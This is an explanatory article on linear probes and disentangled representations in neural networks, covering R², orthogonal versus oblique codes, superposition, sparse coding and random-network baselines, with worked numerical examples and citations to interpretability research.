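# Linear readout and disentangled representation in neural networks

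## What a linear readout is and what "disentangled" can mean

A linear readout, or linear probe, uses a weighted sum of a neural network's activations to predict a variable, such as the tense of a sentence or the size of an object in a picture. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples to learn what information the network carries at a given point in its processing. Neuroscientists use the same method on recordings from populations of neurons.

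A successful probe shows that some direction in the network's internal state predicts the variable, but not that the network stores the variable separately from others. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022), a framework for scoring learned representations, describes an extreme case. If every coordinate of a representation contains a linear mixture of all the variables, with the same amount of information about each, a linear probe can recover every variable perfectly even though the representation's disentanglement score is zero, the lowest possible.

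### Activations, probes and R²

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a vector of numbers called its activation. For example, a network might receive pictures of discs that vary in size s and brightness b. A linear probe for size predicts ŝ = w·h + c, where h is the activation, w is a vector with one weight per coordinate and c is a constant. Linear regression chooses the w and c that minimise the squared error on the labelled examples. For a category, such as past or present tense, the usual choice is a logistic probe, which turns the same kind of weighted sum into a probability.

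A good fit to the training examples proves little, because a probe with enough coordinates can fit even random labels. Researchers therefore hold some examples back and measure the error on those. Suppose four held-out discs have sizes 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the probe predicts 2.5, 3.5, 6.5 and 7.5. Each prediction is off by 0.5, so the squared errors add up to 1. Always guessing the average size, 5, gives squared errors of 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. R² is one minus the probe's total divided by the total for guessing the average, which gives 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and a probe that does only as well as guessing the average has an R² of 0. On held-out examples, R² can also be negative, which means the probe does worse than guessing the average.

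A variable is decodable if a linear probe predicts it on held-out examples. The calculation above does not use brightness, so we can't infer from a high R² for size where the network represents brightness.

### Four senses of "disentangled"

The word "disentangled" covers at least four claims about the disc network:

- The code is additive. The activation is a sum of one contribution from size and one from brightness, and no term depends on the combination of the two.
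- The code is additive and the two variables occupy orthogonal subspaces, meaning that every movement due to size is at right angles to every movement due to brightness. Such a code is also called factored.
- Each coordinate, for example each neuron, responds to one variable at most.
- Size can be changed alone. Some change to the activation alters size, as the rest of the network handles it, and leaves brightness as it was.

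The three claims about the arrangement of the code differ in strength. If each coordinate responds to at most one variable, size and brightness use different coordinates, so their subspaces are orthogonal. An orthogonal code is additive by definition. Neither converse holds, as four small codes for the discs show. A linear probe reads size from all four with an R² of 1.

| Code | Activation | How a probe reads size | Additive | Orthogonal | One variable per coordinate |
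|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | (s, b) | first unit | yes | yes | yes |
| Rotated | (s + b, s − b) | half the sum of the units | yes | yes | no |
| Oblique | (s + b, b) | first unit minus second | yes | no | no |
| Joint | one unit for each pairing of small or large with dim or bright | sum of the two "large" units | no | no | no |

In the rotated code, one extra step of size moves the activation by (1, 1), and one extra step of brightness moves it by (1, −1). These two vectors are the variables' encoding directions, and they are perpendicular because their dot product, 1·1 + 1·(−1), is zero. Yet each unit is mixed, meaning that it responds to both variables. Orthogonality depends only on the angle between the two directions, which doesn't change when both are rotated together relative to the neurons.

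Brains seem to contain both arrangements. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (Higgins, Racanière and Rezende, 2022) reviews evidence that single neurons in the face-selective areas of monkey visual cortex line up one to one with single dimensions of a disentangled artificial network. In monkey prefrontal cortex and hippocampus, the task variables had a geometry like that of a disentangled representation, but rotated relative to the neurons. The strength of this geometric structure correlated with the animals' success at the task, while conventional decoding scores did not.

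Readout cannot distinguish the aligned, rotated and oblique codes because invertible linear transformations don't change what a linear probe can predict. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, classify claims about representations by the transformations under which they remain true. If an invertible matrix A turns every activation h into Ah, a matching change to the probe's weights leaves every prediction unchanged. The best achievable R² therefore stays the same, even if A makes two perpendicular directions almost parallel. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve angles, and a still smaller set, reordering coordinates and flipping their signs, preserves a preference for particular coordinates. In practice, many researchers penalize large weights when they fit a probe, and the fitted probe then depends somewhat on the geometry.

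Whether a variable can be changed alone depends on the later layers, so this property does not fit into the chain. Suppose those layers compute brightness as r·h, for some weights r. Adding a vector d to the activation h changes the computed brightness by r·d, so brightness stays the same only if r·d is zero. This condition does not involve the angle between the two encoding directions. For example, adding (1, 0) in the oblique code changes only size if the later layers compute brightness from the second unit alone. In the aligned code, the same addition changes brightness if the later layers compute it partly from the first unit.

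Some definitions of linear representation include this requirement. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates Park and colleagues' definition, which requires "causal selectivity", meaning that adding any multiple of an attribute's vector must not change the probability the model gives an unrelated attribute.

Whether two vectors count as orthogonal can also depend on how the angle between them is measured. Park and colleagues proposed a "causal inner product" for language models, which adjusts for how the representation vectors covary so that concepts that can vary independently tend to be orthogonal (*When Language Representations Interact*, 2026). Researchers dispute how much such a result proves. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which random vectors were also nearly orthogonal,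 partly because high-dimensional spaces contain many nearly orthogonal directions and partly because the adjustment itself pushes vectors apart.

What angles can show also depends on where in the model they are measured. Inside an attention head, a language model compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors. Transforming all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its counterpart leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Yao and colleagues conclude that angles measured there describe one particular set of weights and support no definite conclusion about the function those weights compute. This objection does not apply to the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its result.

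### Correlated data, overlapping directions and interacting mechanisms

When a probe for size is sensitive to brightness, people often say the two variables are "entangled". The word can refer to the dataset, the activations or the later layers, and each case needs a different remedy.

If the size and brightness of discs have a correlation of 0.9 in the data, a linear probe can predict size with an R² of 0.81 from a network that encodes only brightness. Correlation also distorts measurements of geometry. In the aligned code, size and brightness have one unit each, so their encoding directions are 90 degrees apart. One way to estimate each direction is to measure how the average activation changes as that variable rises. If the two variables have equal variance, this gives estimates of (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), which are only about 6 degrees apart. Balanced data, or comparisons that hold one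 variable fixed, remove the problem.

Encoding directions may not be orthogonal. In the oblique code, they are not orthogonal even when size and brightness are statistically independent, and better data will not change this.

Mechanisms may interact in later layers even if an earlier layer separates them perfectly. For example, a later layer might compute how visible a disc is by multiplying its size by its brightness. The effect of changing the size then depends on the brightness.

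Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, examined several of these possibilities in one experiment. They generated 382,459 training sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain, and controlled how often positive sentiment occurred with the science domain. They then trained linear probes and sparse autoencoders on the activations of two small language models with fixed weights, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a longer vector of mostly zeros, in the hope that each entry, or feature, will stand for one concept. The probes identified the concepts consistently until the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain passed about 0.5, then got worse.

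The sparse features looked well separated by correlational scores, since most were sensitive to only one concept. But when the researchers pushed the activation along the best feature for one concept, the model's treatment of several other concepts often changed too. This happened even though the features hardly interacted, meaning that the effect of pushing one depended little on whether the other was being pushed. Two features can act without interfering with each other and still both change how the model treats the same third concept.

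### How the two ideas developed

Probing and disentanglement developed in different fields. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of probing in language processing, traces the method to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error at naming the object fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last of 16 blocks, almost never rising along the way. Later layers cannot contain more information about the image than earlier ones, because everything they receive passes through those earlier layers. The error falls because the information takes a form that a linear probe can read more easily.

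Belinkov found that researchers had taken high probe accuracy as a sign of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining these terms. They sometimes also took it as evidence of how the network did its own task. But the probe and the network are trained separately, and the probe's accuracy does not show whether the network uses the information the probe extracts.

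Work on disentanglement began with the different goal of training networks whose coordinates each capture one underlying factor of the data. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) introduced three scores, known as DCI. The scores come from fitting a regression from the representation to each factor and recording how much each coordinate contributes to each prediction. Disentanglement (D) is high when a coordinate matters for only one factor, completeness (C) is high when a factor depends on only one coordinate, and informativeness (I) reflects the prediction error. For coordinate i, D_i = 1 − H(P_i), where P_i lists the share of that coordinate's importance for each factor and H is the entropy of those shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The overall D is the average of D_i over coordinates, weighted by their importance.

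In their tests on computer-generated pictures of a teapot in varying poses and colours, lower prediction error did not always mean better disentanglement. With random forests as the regressors, a variational autoencoder had a lower error than InfoGAN, another generative model (0.09 against 0.13), but also a lower disentanglement score (0.86 against 0.91).

D measures alignment with coordinates, so a code with overlapping directions can outscore an orthogonal one. This happens with the disc codes. The rotated code scores 0 because each unit matters equally for size and brightness. The oblique code scores about 0.38, if the two variables are independent and equally spread out, because its first unit matters for size alone. Eastwood and Williams note that when the data fix the factors only up to a rotation, informativeness remains valid but the other two scores do not.

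*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) defines disentanglement without reference to coordinates. It starts from transformations of the world that alter one property and leave the rest alone, such as moving an object sideways or changing its colour. A representation is disentangled, on this definition, if it splits into independent subspaces, each of which responds to one group of transformations and is unaffected by all the others. The subspaces may have several dimensions and need not line up with the axes or be at right angles to each other, so the aligned, rotated and oblique codes all satisfy the definition, and only the joint code fails. The definition excludes some intuitive cases. For example, the result of rotating an object about three axes depends on the order of the rotations, so no representation can disentangle them from one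 another.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Much of the current discussion concerns the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022 as the claim that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version faces counterexamples, such as language models that represent the days of the week on a circle. Yao and colleagues consider the circle compatible with linearity, because it lies in a plane and a linear feature may have more than one dimension. The weak version is hard to refute, because its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature is not one of the linear ones.

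A linear probe's accuracy also depends on how the experimenter defines the feature. In a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, probes reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy when classifying pieces as black or white, and 99 per cent when classifying them as "my piece" or "your piece".

Lee and colleagues therefore propose that every claim should name a model, a location in it, a feature and a set of inputs. The feature counts as linearly represented there if some linear function of the activation predicts it within a stated error. The further claim that the network uses that representation requires an intervention. Being linearly represented thus means being decodable, and this criterion involves no variable other than the one being predicted. A claim that a feature is also separate has to specify which other variables it is separate from, and in which of the four senses.

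## How a probe reads a variable from overlapping codes

In the oblique disc code, the encoding directions for size and brightness are only 45 degrees apart, yet a linear probe recovers size with an R² of 1. This works because the probe's weight vector is perpendicular to the brightness direction; it doesn't have to point along the size direction. The same method works for any two directions that are not parallel, and the overlap makes recovery less accurate only when there is noise.

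### Two overlapping directions

Suppose that an activation is h = a·u + b·v + ε. Here a and b are two variables, such as size and brightness. Their encoding directions u and v have length 1 and an angle θ between them, and ε is noise. A probe with weights w returns

w·h = a(w·u) + b(w·v) + w·ε.

The output equals a plus noise, with no contribution from b, if w·u = 1 and w·v = 0. To satisfy the second condition, start from u and subtract the part of it that lies along v. Since u·v = cosθ, that part is cosθ·v, which leaves u − cosθ·v. The dot product of this vector with u is 1 − cos²θ, or sin²θ, so dividing by sin²θ satisfies the first condition as well:

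w = (u − cosθ·v)/sin²θ.

The division is possible whenever u and v are linearly independent, meaning neither is a multiple of the other. For example, if u = (1, 0) and v = (0.8, 0.6), which are about 37 degrees apart, the formula gives w = (1, −1.33). A disc with a = 3 and b = 5 produces the activation (7, 3), and the probe returns 7 − 4 = 3, the value of a.

Overlap makes the weight vector w longer. Its length is 1/sinθ, so noise with variance σ² in every dimension adds an error with variance σ²/sin²θ to the probe's output. At 37 degrees, the error variance is 2.8 times what it would be with orthogonal directions, and at 8 degrees it is about 50 times. As the overlap grows, w also moves away from the encoding direction u. At 8 degrees of separation, w is 82 degrees away from u, which matters if w is used to steer the network.

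When noise is high, the probe with the smallest squared error doesn't cancel b completely. It accepts some error from b in return for shorter weights. If a and b are independent and both have variance 1, the best possible R² is

R² = 1 − σ²(1 + σ²)/((1 + σ²)² − cos²θ).

| cosθ | Angle between u and v | Best R², noise variance 0.01 | Best R², noise variance 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0.990 | 0.9999 |
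| 0.8 | 37° | 0.973 | 0.9997 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.75 | 0.995 |

When noise is low, a probe can therefore reach a high R² even if the directions overlap heavily. Two directions only 8 degrees apart give a higher R² at the lower noise level than orthogonal directions do at the higher one. Inferring the angle from R² requires knowing the noise level.

In the case where the best probe reaches an R² of 0.75, a probe that cancelled b exactly would reach only 0.50. The best probe does better because it doesn't fully cancel b, so its prediction of a rises by about 0.25 for every unit of b.

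A trained network usually produces the same activation each time it processes the same input, whereas brain recordings vary from trial to trial even when the stimulus stays the same. For a probe reading one variable from a network, the noise is therefore the variation in activations caused by everything else that differs between inputs, including variables the experimenter has not named.

### Many variables

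With n variables, the activation is h = z₁u₁ + … + zₙuₙ + ε, or h = Uz + ε, where the columns of U are the encoding directions. If no direction is a weighted sum of the others, the pseudo-inverse U⁺ = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ satisfies U⁺U = I, the identity matrix. Multiplying the activation by U⁺ therefore gives z + U⁺ε. Each row of U⁺ is a probe that responds to one variable and cancels the others.

The noise variance for variable i now grows by a factor of 1/sin²θᵢ, where θᵢ is the angle between uᵢ and the whole subspace that the other directions span. Considering the directions only in pairs can underestimate this increase. For example, three directions in three-dimensional space can each be about 119 degrees from the other two. Any two of them alone would raise the noise variance by a factor of 1.3, but all three together raise it by a factor of 17, because they lie almost in one plane.

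The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the output of any linear readout into a sum of three terms: the signal from the variable being read, the cross-talk from other variables, and a residual. Cross-talk depends on the overlap between the probe direction for that variable and the encoding directions of the others. The overlap between encoding directions does not enter the sum.

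*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that a variable's encoding and probe directions can be nearly perpendicular. Its construction starts from nearly orthogonal vectors, one per variable. Adding one long vector to all of them gives the encoding directions, and adding a second long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, gives the probe directions. Suppose all these vectors are exactly orthogonal, and each added vector is three times as long as a starting vector. Any two encoding directions then have a cosine of 0.9, as do any two probe directions. Each variable's encoding direction has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own probe direction, but the probes still read every variable exactly.

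Limiting the lengths of the vectors rules out such codes. Garg and colleagues prove that if all encoding and probe vectors have length at most 1 and the reading errors are close to zero, then each probe must nearly coincide with its encoding direction, and the encoding directions must be nearly orthogonal. In the two-direction code, for example, w has length 1/sinθ, which exceeds 1 unless the directions are orthogonal. To use this result, a researcher needs to know the lengths of both the probe vectors and the encoding vectors, because doubling all the activations halves the weights that a probe needs.

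### Codes that are not additive

So far every activation has been a sum of separate contributions, which linear readout does not require, as the joint disc code showed. Let size and brightness be binary, with 0 for small or dim and 1 for large or bright, and compare that code with a factored one:

| Size, brightness | Factored code | Joint code |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
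| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

The four activations of the factored code form a square. Those of the joint code are equally far apart and form a regular tetrahedron. In the joint code, the weights (0, 0, 1, 1) read size exactly and (0, 1, 0, 1) read brightness exactly. The weights (0, 1, 1, 0) read the XOR of size and brightness, which is 1 when exactly one of the two variables is 1.

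No linear probe can read the XOR from the square. A linear probe's prediction is a weighted sum plus a constant, so its predictions add up to the same total for both pairs of opposite corners. The XOR values add up to 0 for one pair and 2 for the other. When all four combinations are equally common, the best R² is 0. Probing for the XOR therefore distinguishes these two codes, but probing for size and brightness cannot.

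The joint code also has orthogonal mean differences, which people might take as a sign of a factored code. Average activation changes by (−½, −½, ½, ½) from small to large discs and by (−½, ½, −½, ½) from dim to bright ones, and the dot product of these two vectors is zero. Each vector is also an exact probe when given a constant term of ½. So neither orthogonal mean differences nor orthogonal probe directions show that a code is factored.

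The effect of size on the activation depends on brightness, which shows that the code is joint. Making a dim disc large moves the activation by (−1, 0, 1, 0), while making a bright disc large moves it by (0, −1, 0, 1). These two movements are perpendicular, whereas in an additive code they would be identical.

An XOR can be linearly decodable without a full joint code. *Compressed Computation* (2025) analyses a small network trained to compute the AND of pairs of its inputs. Both an individual input and its XOR with another input were linearly decodable from the network's neurons. The weight vector reported for the XOR is about 2.4 times as long as the one for the single input, so a probe fitted with a penalty on large weights would tend to favour the single input. In the joint code above, the weight vectors for size and for the XOR have the same length, so such a penalty would favour neither.

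The direction that encodes a variable can also change with context. Suppose that h = a·u_b, where u₀ and u₁ are perpendicular unit vectors, so that a lies along u₀ when b is 0 and along u₁ when b is 1. The probe w = u₀ + u₁ reads a exactly in both contexts, since its dot product with either vector is 1. A researcher who finds this probe might conclude that the network encodes a in one fixed direction, although the network uses two and w matches neither. Training on data from one context alone would give a different probe, which matters when testing whether probes transfer between contexts.

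More contexts add noise, because the sum of K perpendicular directions has a squared length of K. If a has mean 0 and variance 1 and the contexts are equally common, the best R² is 1/(1 + Kσ²). With a noise variance σ² of 0.01, this is 0.98 for two contexts and 0.91 for ten. The directions don't have to be perpendicular. With two contexts, a scaled sum of the two directions reads the variable a unless they are exactly opposite.

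Whether a code counts as additive depends on which variables the researcher uses to describe it. If a takes only the values −1 and 1, the four activations of the two-context code, u₀, −u₀, u₁ and −u₁, form a square. A linear probe can read a along one side of the square and the XOR of a and b (with −1 counted as 0) along the other, but no linear probe does better than chance on b. The code is therefore factored for a and the XOR, but not even additive for a and b.

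### More variables than dimensions

A layer with d dimensions has at most d linearly independent directions. If a network represents more than d variables, some directions are weighted sums of others, and a probe for one variable can no longer cancel all the others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this arrangement, called superposition, in small networks with many variables and few dimensions. The networks represented more variables than they had dimensions when the variables were sparse, meaning that each was zero on most inputs.

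Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, which stores two variables in one number, h = z₁ − z₂. Each variable is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. Although this code is linear, the best linear prediction of z₁ has an R² of only ½ however rare the variables are, because each contributes half of the variance of h. A nonlinear readout can recover z₁ almost perfectly when p is small. It replaces negative values of h with zero, so it errs only when both variables are 1, and its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.99 when p is 0.01.

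According to a bound in the same survey, the average R² of the best linear probes for n uncorrelated variables in a d-dimensional layer is at most d/n. So if linear probes read all n variables almost perfectly, the layer must have about n dimensions or more. The bound does not determine the angles between the directions.

For rare variables, a probe can have a low R² and still classify almost perfectly. In the code h = z₁ − z₂, checking whether h exceeds ½ identifies z₁ correctly unless both variables are 1. A larger example has a million variables, 100 of them equal to 1 on each input and the rest 0, with random encoding directions in 20,000 dimensions. A probe that points along a variable's own direction picks up cross-talk with a variance of about 100/20,000, or 0.005. Its output is therefore about 1 when the variable is present and about 0 when it is absent, with a standard deviation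 of about 0.07, so the two cases are easy to distinguish. Yet the average R² cannot exceed 0.02, because each variable is present on only one input in 10,000 and has a variance of only 0.0001. On a balanced sample, where the variable is present half the time, the same probe would have an R² of about 0.98. A paper that reports R² should therefore state how common the variable was in the test data.

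The limit of d/n assumes uncorrelated variables, and correlation relaxes it. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) describes "linear superposition", in which overlapping directions help a linear readout. If n correlated variables vary along only d independent dimensions, a linear readout can recover all n from d numbers. In the paper's main experiment, a network compressed records showing which of 10,000 common words occurred in passages of Wikipedia text. In 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle, and "Christmas" lined up with the months it tends to occur with, so the presence of "December" in a passage helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". Such cross-talk raises accuracy only while the usual correlations hold.

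### How many dimensions linear readout needs

Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions a layer needs to represent n variables if one fixed linear probe per variable must work on every input with at most k active (nonzero) variables. Each reading may be off by at most ε. A number of dimensions proportional to k² log n is enough. The errors from k active variables can add up, so each may contribute at most ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by up to roughly √(log n/d), and setting this equal to ε/k gives d ≈ k² log n/ε². For fixed k and ε, the number of variables can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

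Garg and colleagues also prove that the number of dimensions must still grow almost with the square of k, whatever encoding and probe directions are chosen. Adding a constant and an increasing activation function to each probe does not help, because this preserves the order of the readings, so a threshold on the original readings could already make the same separation. A decoder that searches for the sparsest set of variables consistent with the activation needs only about k log(n/k) dimensions. They therefore treat linear representation, in which activations are a weighted sum of directions, and linear accessibility, in which linear probes recover the variables, as two separate claims.

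The square of k comes from requiring the probes to work on every possible combination. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) requires only that, for a given set of active variables and randomly chosen encoding directions, all readings be accurate with high probability. Cross-talk then has random signs and partly cancels out, so its typical size grows with the square root of k. Without noise, (2k/ε²)·ln(2n/δ) dimensions are enough to keep every error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

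For a million variables with 100 active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1 per cent, Vompa's formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. The random construction in Garg and colleagues' proof would need about 2.2 million, more than giving each variable its own dimension. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a common size for a language model, Vompa's guarantee covers about 26 active variables. Linear probes may work with more, since the formula gives a sufficient number of dimensions, not a necessary one.

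In this analysis, the variances of noise and cross-talk add up toward the same error limit, so a layer with more noise tolerates fewer active variables. The guarantee also assumes that encoding directions are random and unrelated to which variables occur together. Trained networks break this assumption when they place related concepts close to each other. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

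### When a linear code defeats a linear probe

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that researchers routinely confuse linear representation with linear accessibility. Under superposition, a boundary that is flat in the space of the variables can become curved or broken in the space of the activations, and then no linear probe can match it. They estimate that recovering a million concepts, with 100 active, would take about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. These figures show at most the rough size of the gap, because they leave out the unknown constants in the underlying formulas and because, for these values, the lower bound that Garg and colleagues prove for numerical readings would apply only to errors larger than 2, while the variables themselves run from −1 to 1.

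The paper's smallest example shows how a probe can be perfect on its training data and still fail on new data. Three variables between 0 and 1 are encoded along directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and the vector for z₁ is twice as long as the other two. At most two variables are active at a time. The probe has to detect whether z₁ is above ½. The training data include z₁ with z₂ and z₂ with z₃, but never z₁ with z₃. A probe that cancels z₂ exactly returns z₁ − z₃/2. It makes no errors in training, because z₃ is never active there together with z₁. When z₁ and z₃ are both active, the probe underestimates z₁, and its accuracy falls to 75 per cent.

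Barin-Pacela and colleagues then tested larger synthetic codes, again on combinations missing from the training data. They compared linear probes with sparse coding, which runs a separate search on each activation to find a few variables that would reproduce it. Sparse coding with the true encoding directions classified about 97 per cent of the new combinations correctly at every size, so the information was still in the activations. When it had to learn the directions from the data, it reached 92 per cent with up to 500 variables, compared with 83 per cent for the linear probe. With many more variables, it failed to find the right directions and did worse than the probe.

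In the largest code, which had 10,000 variables, the average correlation between the linear readings and the true variables fell to 0.07. The readout for the one variable tested still ranked a positive example above a negative one about 93 per cent of the time. Barin-Pacela and colleagues see this as a warning that success on a single label can hide a failure to recover the variables as a whole. The d/n limit predicts part of the drop in correlation, because it applies to any linear readout of that many independent variables, however well it classifies each one.

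The advantage of sparse coding over a linear probe nearly disappeared in real language models. Averaged over eight text-classification datasets, sparse coding scored 92.38 per cent on Pythia-70M against 92.21 for the probe, and 95.79 per cent on Gemma-2-2B against 95.62. These tests used ordinary held-out text, and no public benchmark in natural language withholds known combinations of concepts from training. Nobody has therefore measured how often linear probes of language models fail in the way that results on synthetic codes predict.

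## Checking the probe against random networks and measuring the variable's share of activity

A linear probe can score well on a network that never learned the variable. The probe may have memorised the labels, or the input may already contain the variable in a form that random weights preserve. Researchers test the first possibility by training the probe on random labels, and the second by training it on the activations of an untrained network. Even if the probe beats both baselines, its score doesn't show how much of the activation the variable accounts for. To measure that share, researchers run a regression in the opposite direction, predicting the activations from the variables.

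### Random labels

In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many labellings of a set of points a flat boundary can separate, which shows when a linear probe has enough coordinates to fit any labels. Take P points in N dimensions, and suppose that every set of N or fewer points is linearly independent. There are 2^P ways to divide the points into two classes. By Cover's theorem, which *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) restates, a boundary through the origin can produce exactly

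2·[C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)]

of them, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If P is no larger than N, this equals 2^P, so the probe can fit every labelling. A constant term gives the probe one extra dimension. For example, the factored disc code has 4 activations in 2 + 1 dimensions, which gives 14 of the 16 labellings. The two exceptions are the XOR of size and brightness and its opposite.

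*Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* (2021) notes that, in high dimensions, the fraction of labellings a linear probe can separate approaches 1 when there are fewer than twice as many points as dimensions. The fraction drops sharply around that limit. In a layer with 768 dimensions, a probe with a constant term can separate more than 99.9 per cent of the labellings of 1,400 points, but fewer than one in 10,000 of the labellings of 1,700 points. These figures are upper limits, because linear dependencies among the points reduce the number of separable labellings (*Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026)).

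Testing on held-out examples exposes this kind of fitting, unless those examples repeat something the probe can memorise, such as words in text. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this repetition helps a probe that predicts parts of speech. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word and remembering its tag.

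On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on random tags. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3 per cent on the real tags and 92.8 per cent on the random ones. The hidden layer therefore barely improved accuracy on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising random tags. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's real and random accuracy its selectivity. The word also has an unrelated use, describing interventions that change one variable and leave others alone.

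Later work disputed what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for the control task only memorises. The task never requires a model to label the same word differently in different sentences, as a real tagger must when "love" is a noun in one and a verb in another. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so the score depends on the activations as well as the probe.

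A control is most informative when its random labels preserve the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate successful from failed hidden states of language models. Success rates differed by position, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate. The paper measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

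### Untrained networks

A probe can pass a random-label test on a network that has learned nothing. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) probed SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules by assembling purchasable ingredients through known reactions. Linear probes predicted molecular size with an R² of 0.996 and drug-likeness with 0.59. With shuffled labels the probes did no better than chance, so memorisation did not explain the scores.

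The researchers then gave the same 32,054 molecules to an untrained network with the same architecture. Its probe scores were within 0.036 of the trained network's for all eleven properties. For drug-likeness, the two scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Each property is a function of the molecular graph, which both networks receive as input. Only the trained network generates good molecules, so training clearly changed it, but these probes could not detect the change. The comparison used a single random initialisation, although using more is unlikely to make the 0.005 gap for drug-likeness important.

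*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found responses to photographs in a dead salmon. The test fits the same probe to B randomised networks and counts the number m on which it scores at least as well as on the trained network. The p-value is (1 + m)/(B + 1), so with 100 random networks it cannot fall below 0.0099.

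The paper applied the test to BERT, a language model. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on random networks. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. The other layers also carry information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available from the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the model's input.

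The claim being tested determines which parts of the network to randomise. The paper's test on Pythia-160M, another language model, kept the learned embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. Embeddings of place names alone predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. Randomising the whole model would have attributed geographic information in the learned embeddings to the layers.

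### Why random features make variables readable

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains why a wide enough random network supports accurate linear readout. A random feature is a fixed nonlinear function of the input with random parameters, such as cos(w·x + b) for a random w and b. Many smooth variables can be written as a weighted average over all such functions. A layer with d random features samples d of these functions, and a linear probe can form the same weighted average over the sample.

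As with any average over a random sample, the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. It is at most K²R²/d, where K is a bound on the size of the features and R, which has nothing to do with R², measures how complicated the variable is as a function of the input. To read k variables with a total squared error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

d ≥ kK²R²/(εδ).

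This argument holds even if the network hasn't learned the variables and they account for little of the activation. Whether the few hundred or thousand dimensions of a real layer are enough depends on the variable and has to be measured.

### Measuring the variables' share

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast such networks with what they call a linear world model, in which the chosen variables account for most of the variation in the activations. Let z̃ be the variables after rescaling them to be uncorrelated with variance 1. The activation is then

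h = W·z̃ + μ + e,

where μ is a constant and e is a residual uncorrelated with z̃. Linear regression can write any activation in this form. The definition gets its content from a limit on the residual: its variance, summed over all coordinates, must be at most σ² times the variance of W·z̃, for some small σ².

The first diagnostic measures the split directly. Reverse R² is the R² of a regression that predicts the activations from the variables:

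reverse R² = V_z/(V_z + V_e),

where V_z is the total variance of the part of the activation that is linear in the variables, and V_e is the total variance of the rest. A linear world model has a reverse R² of at least 1/(1 + σ²).

Suppose the disc network has three units, one each for size, brightness and an unrelated property such as texture. Size and brightness each have variance 1, and texture has variance 2. A probe reads size and brightness perfectly, but their reverse R² is 2/4, or 0.5. If the experimenter had chosen size alone, the reverse R² would be 0.25. Reverse R² depends on the whole set of chosen variables, while the forward R² for size stays the same.

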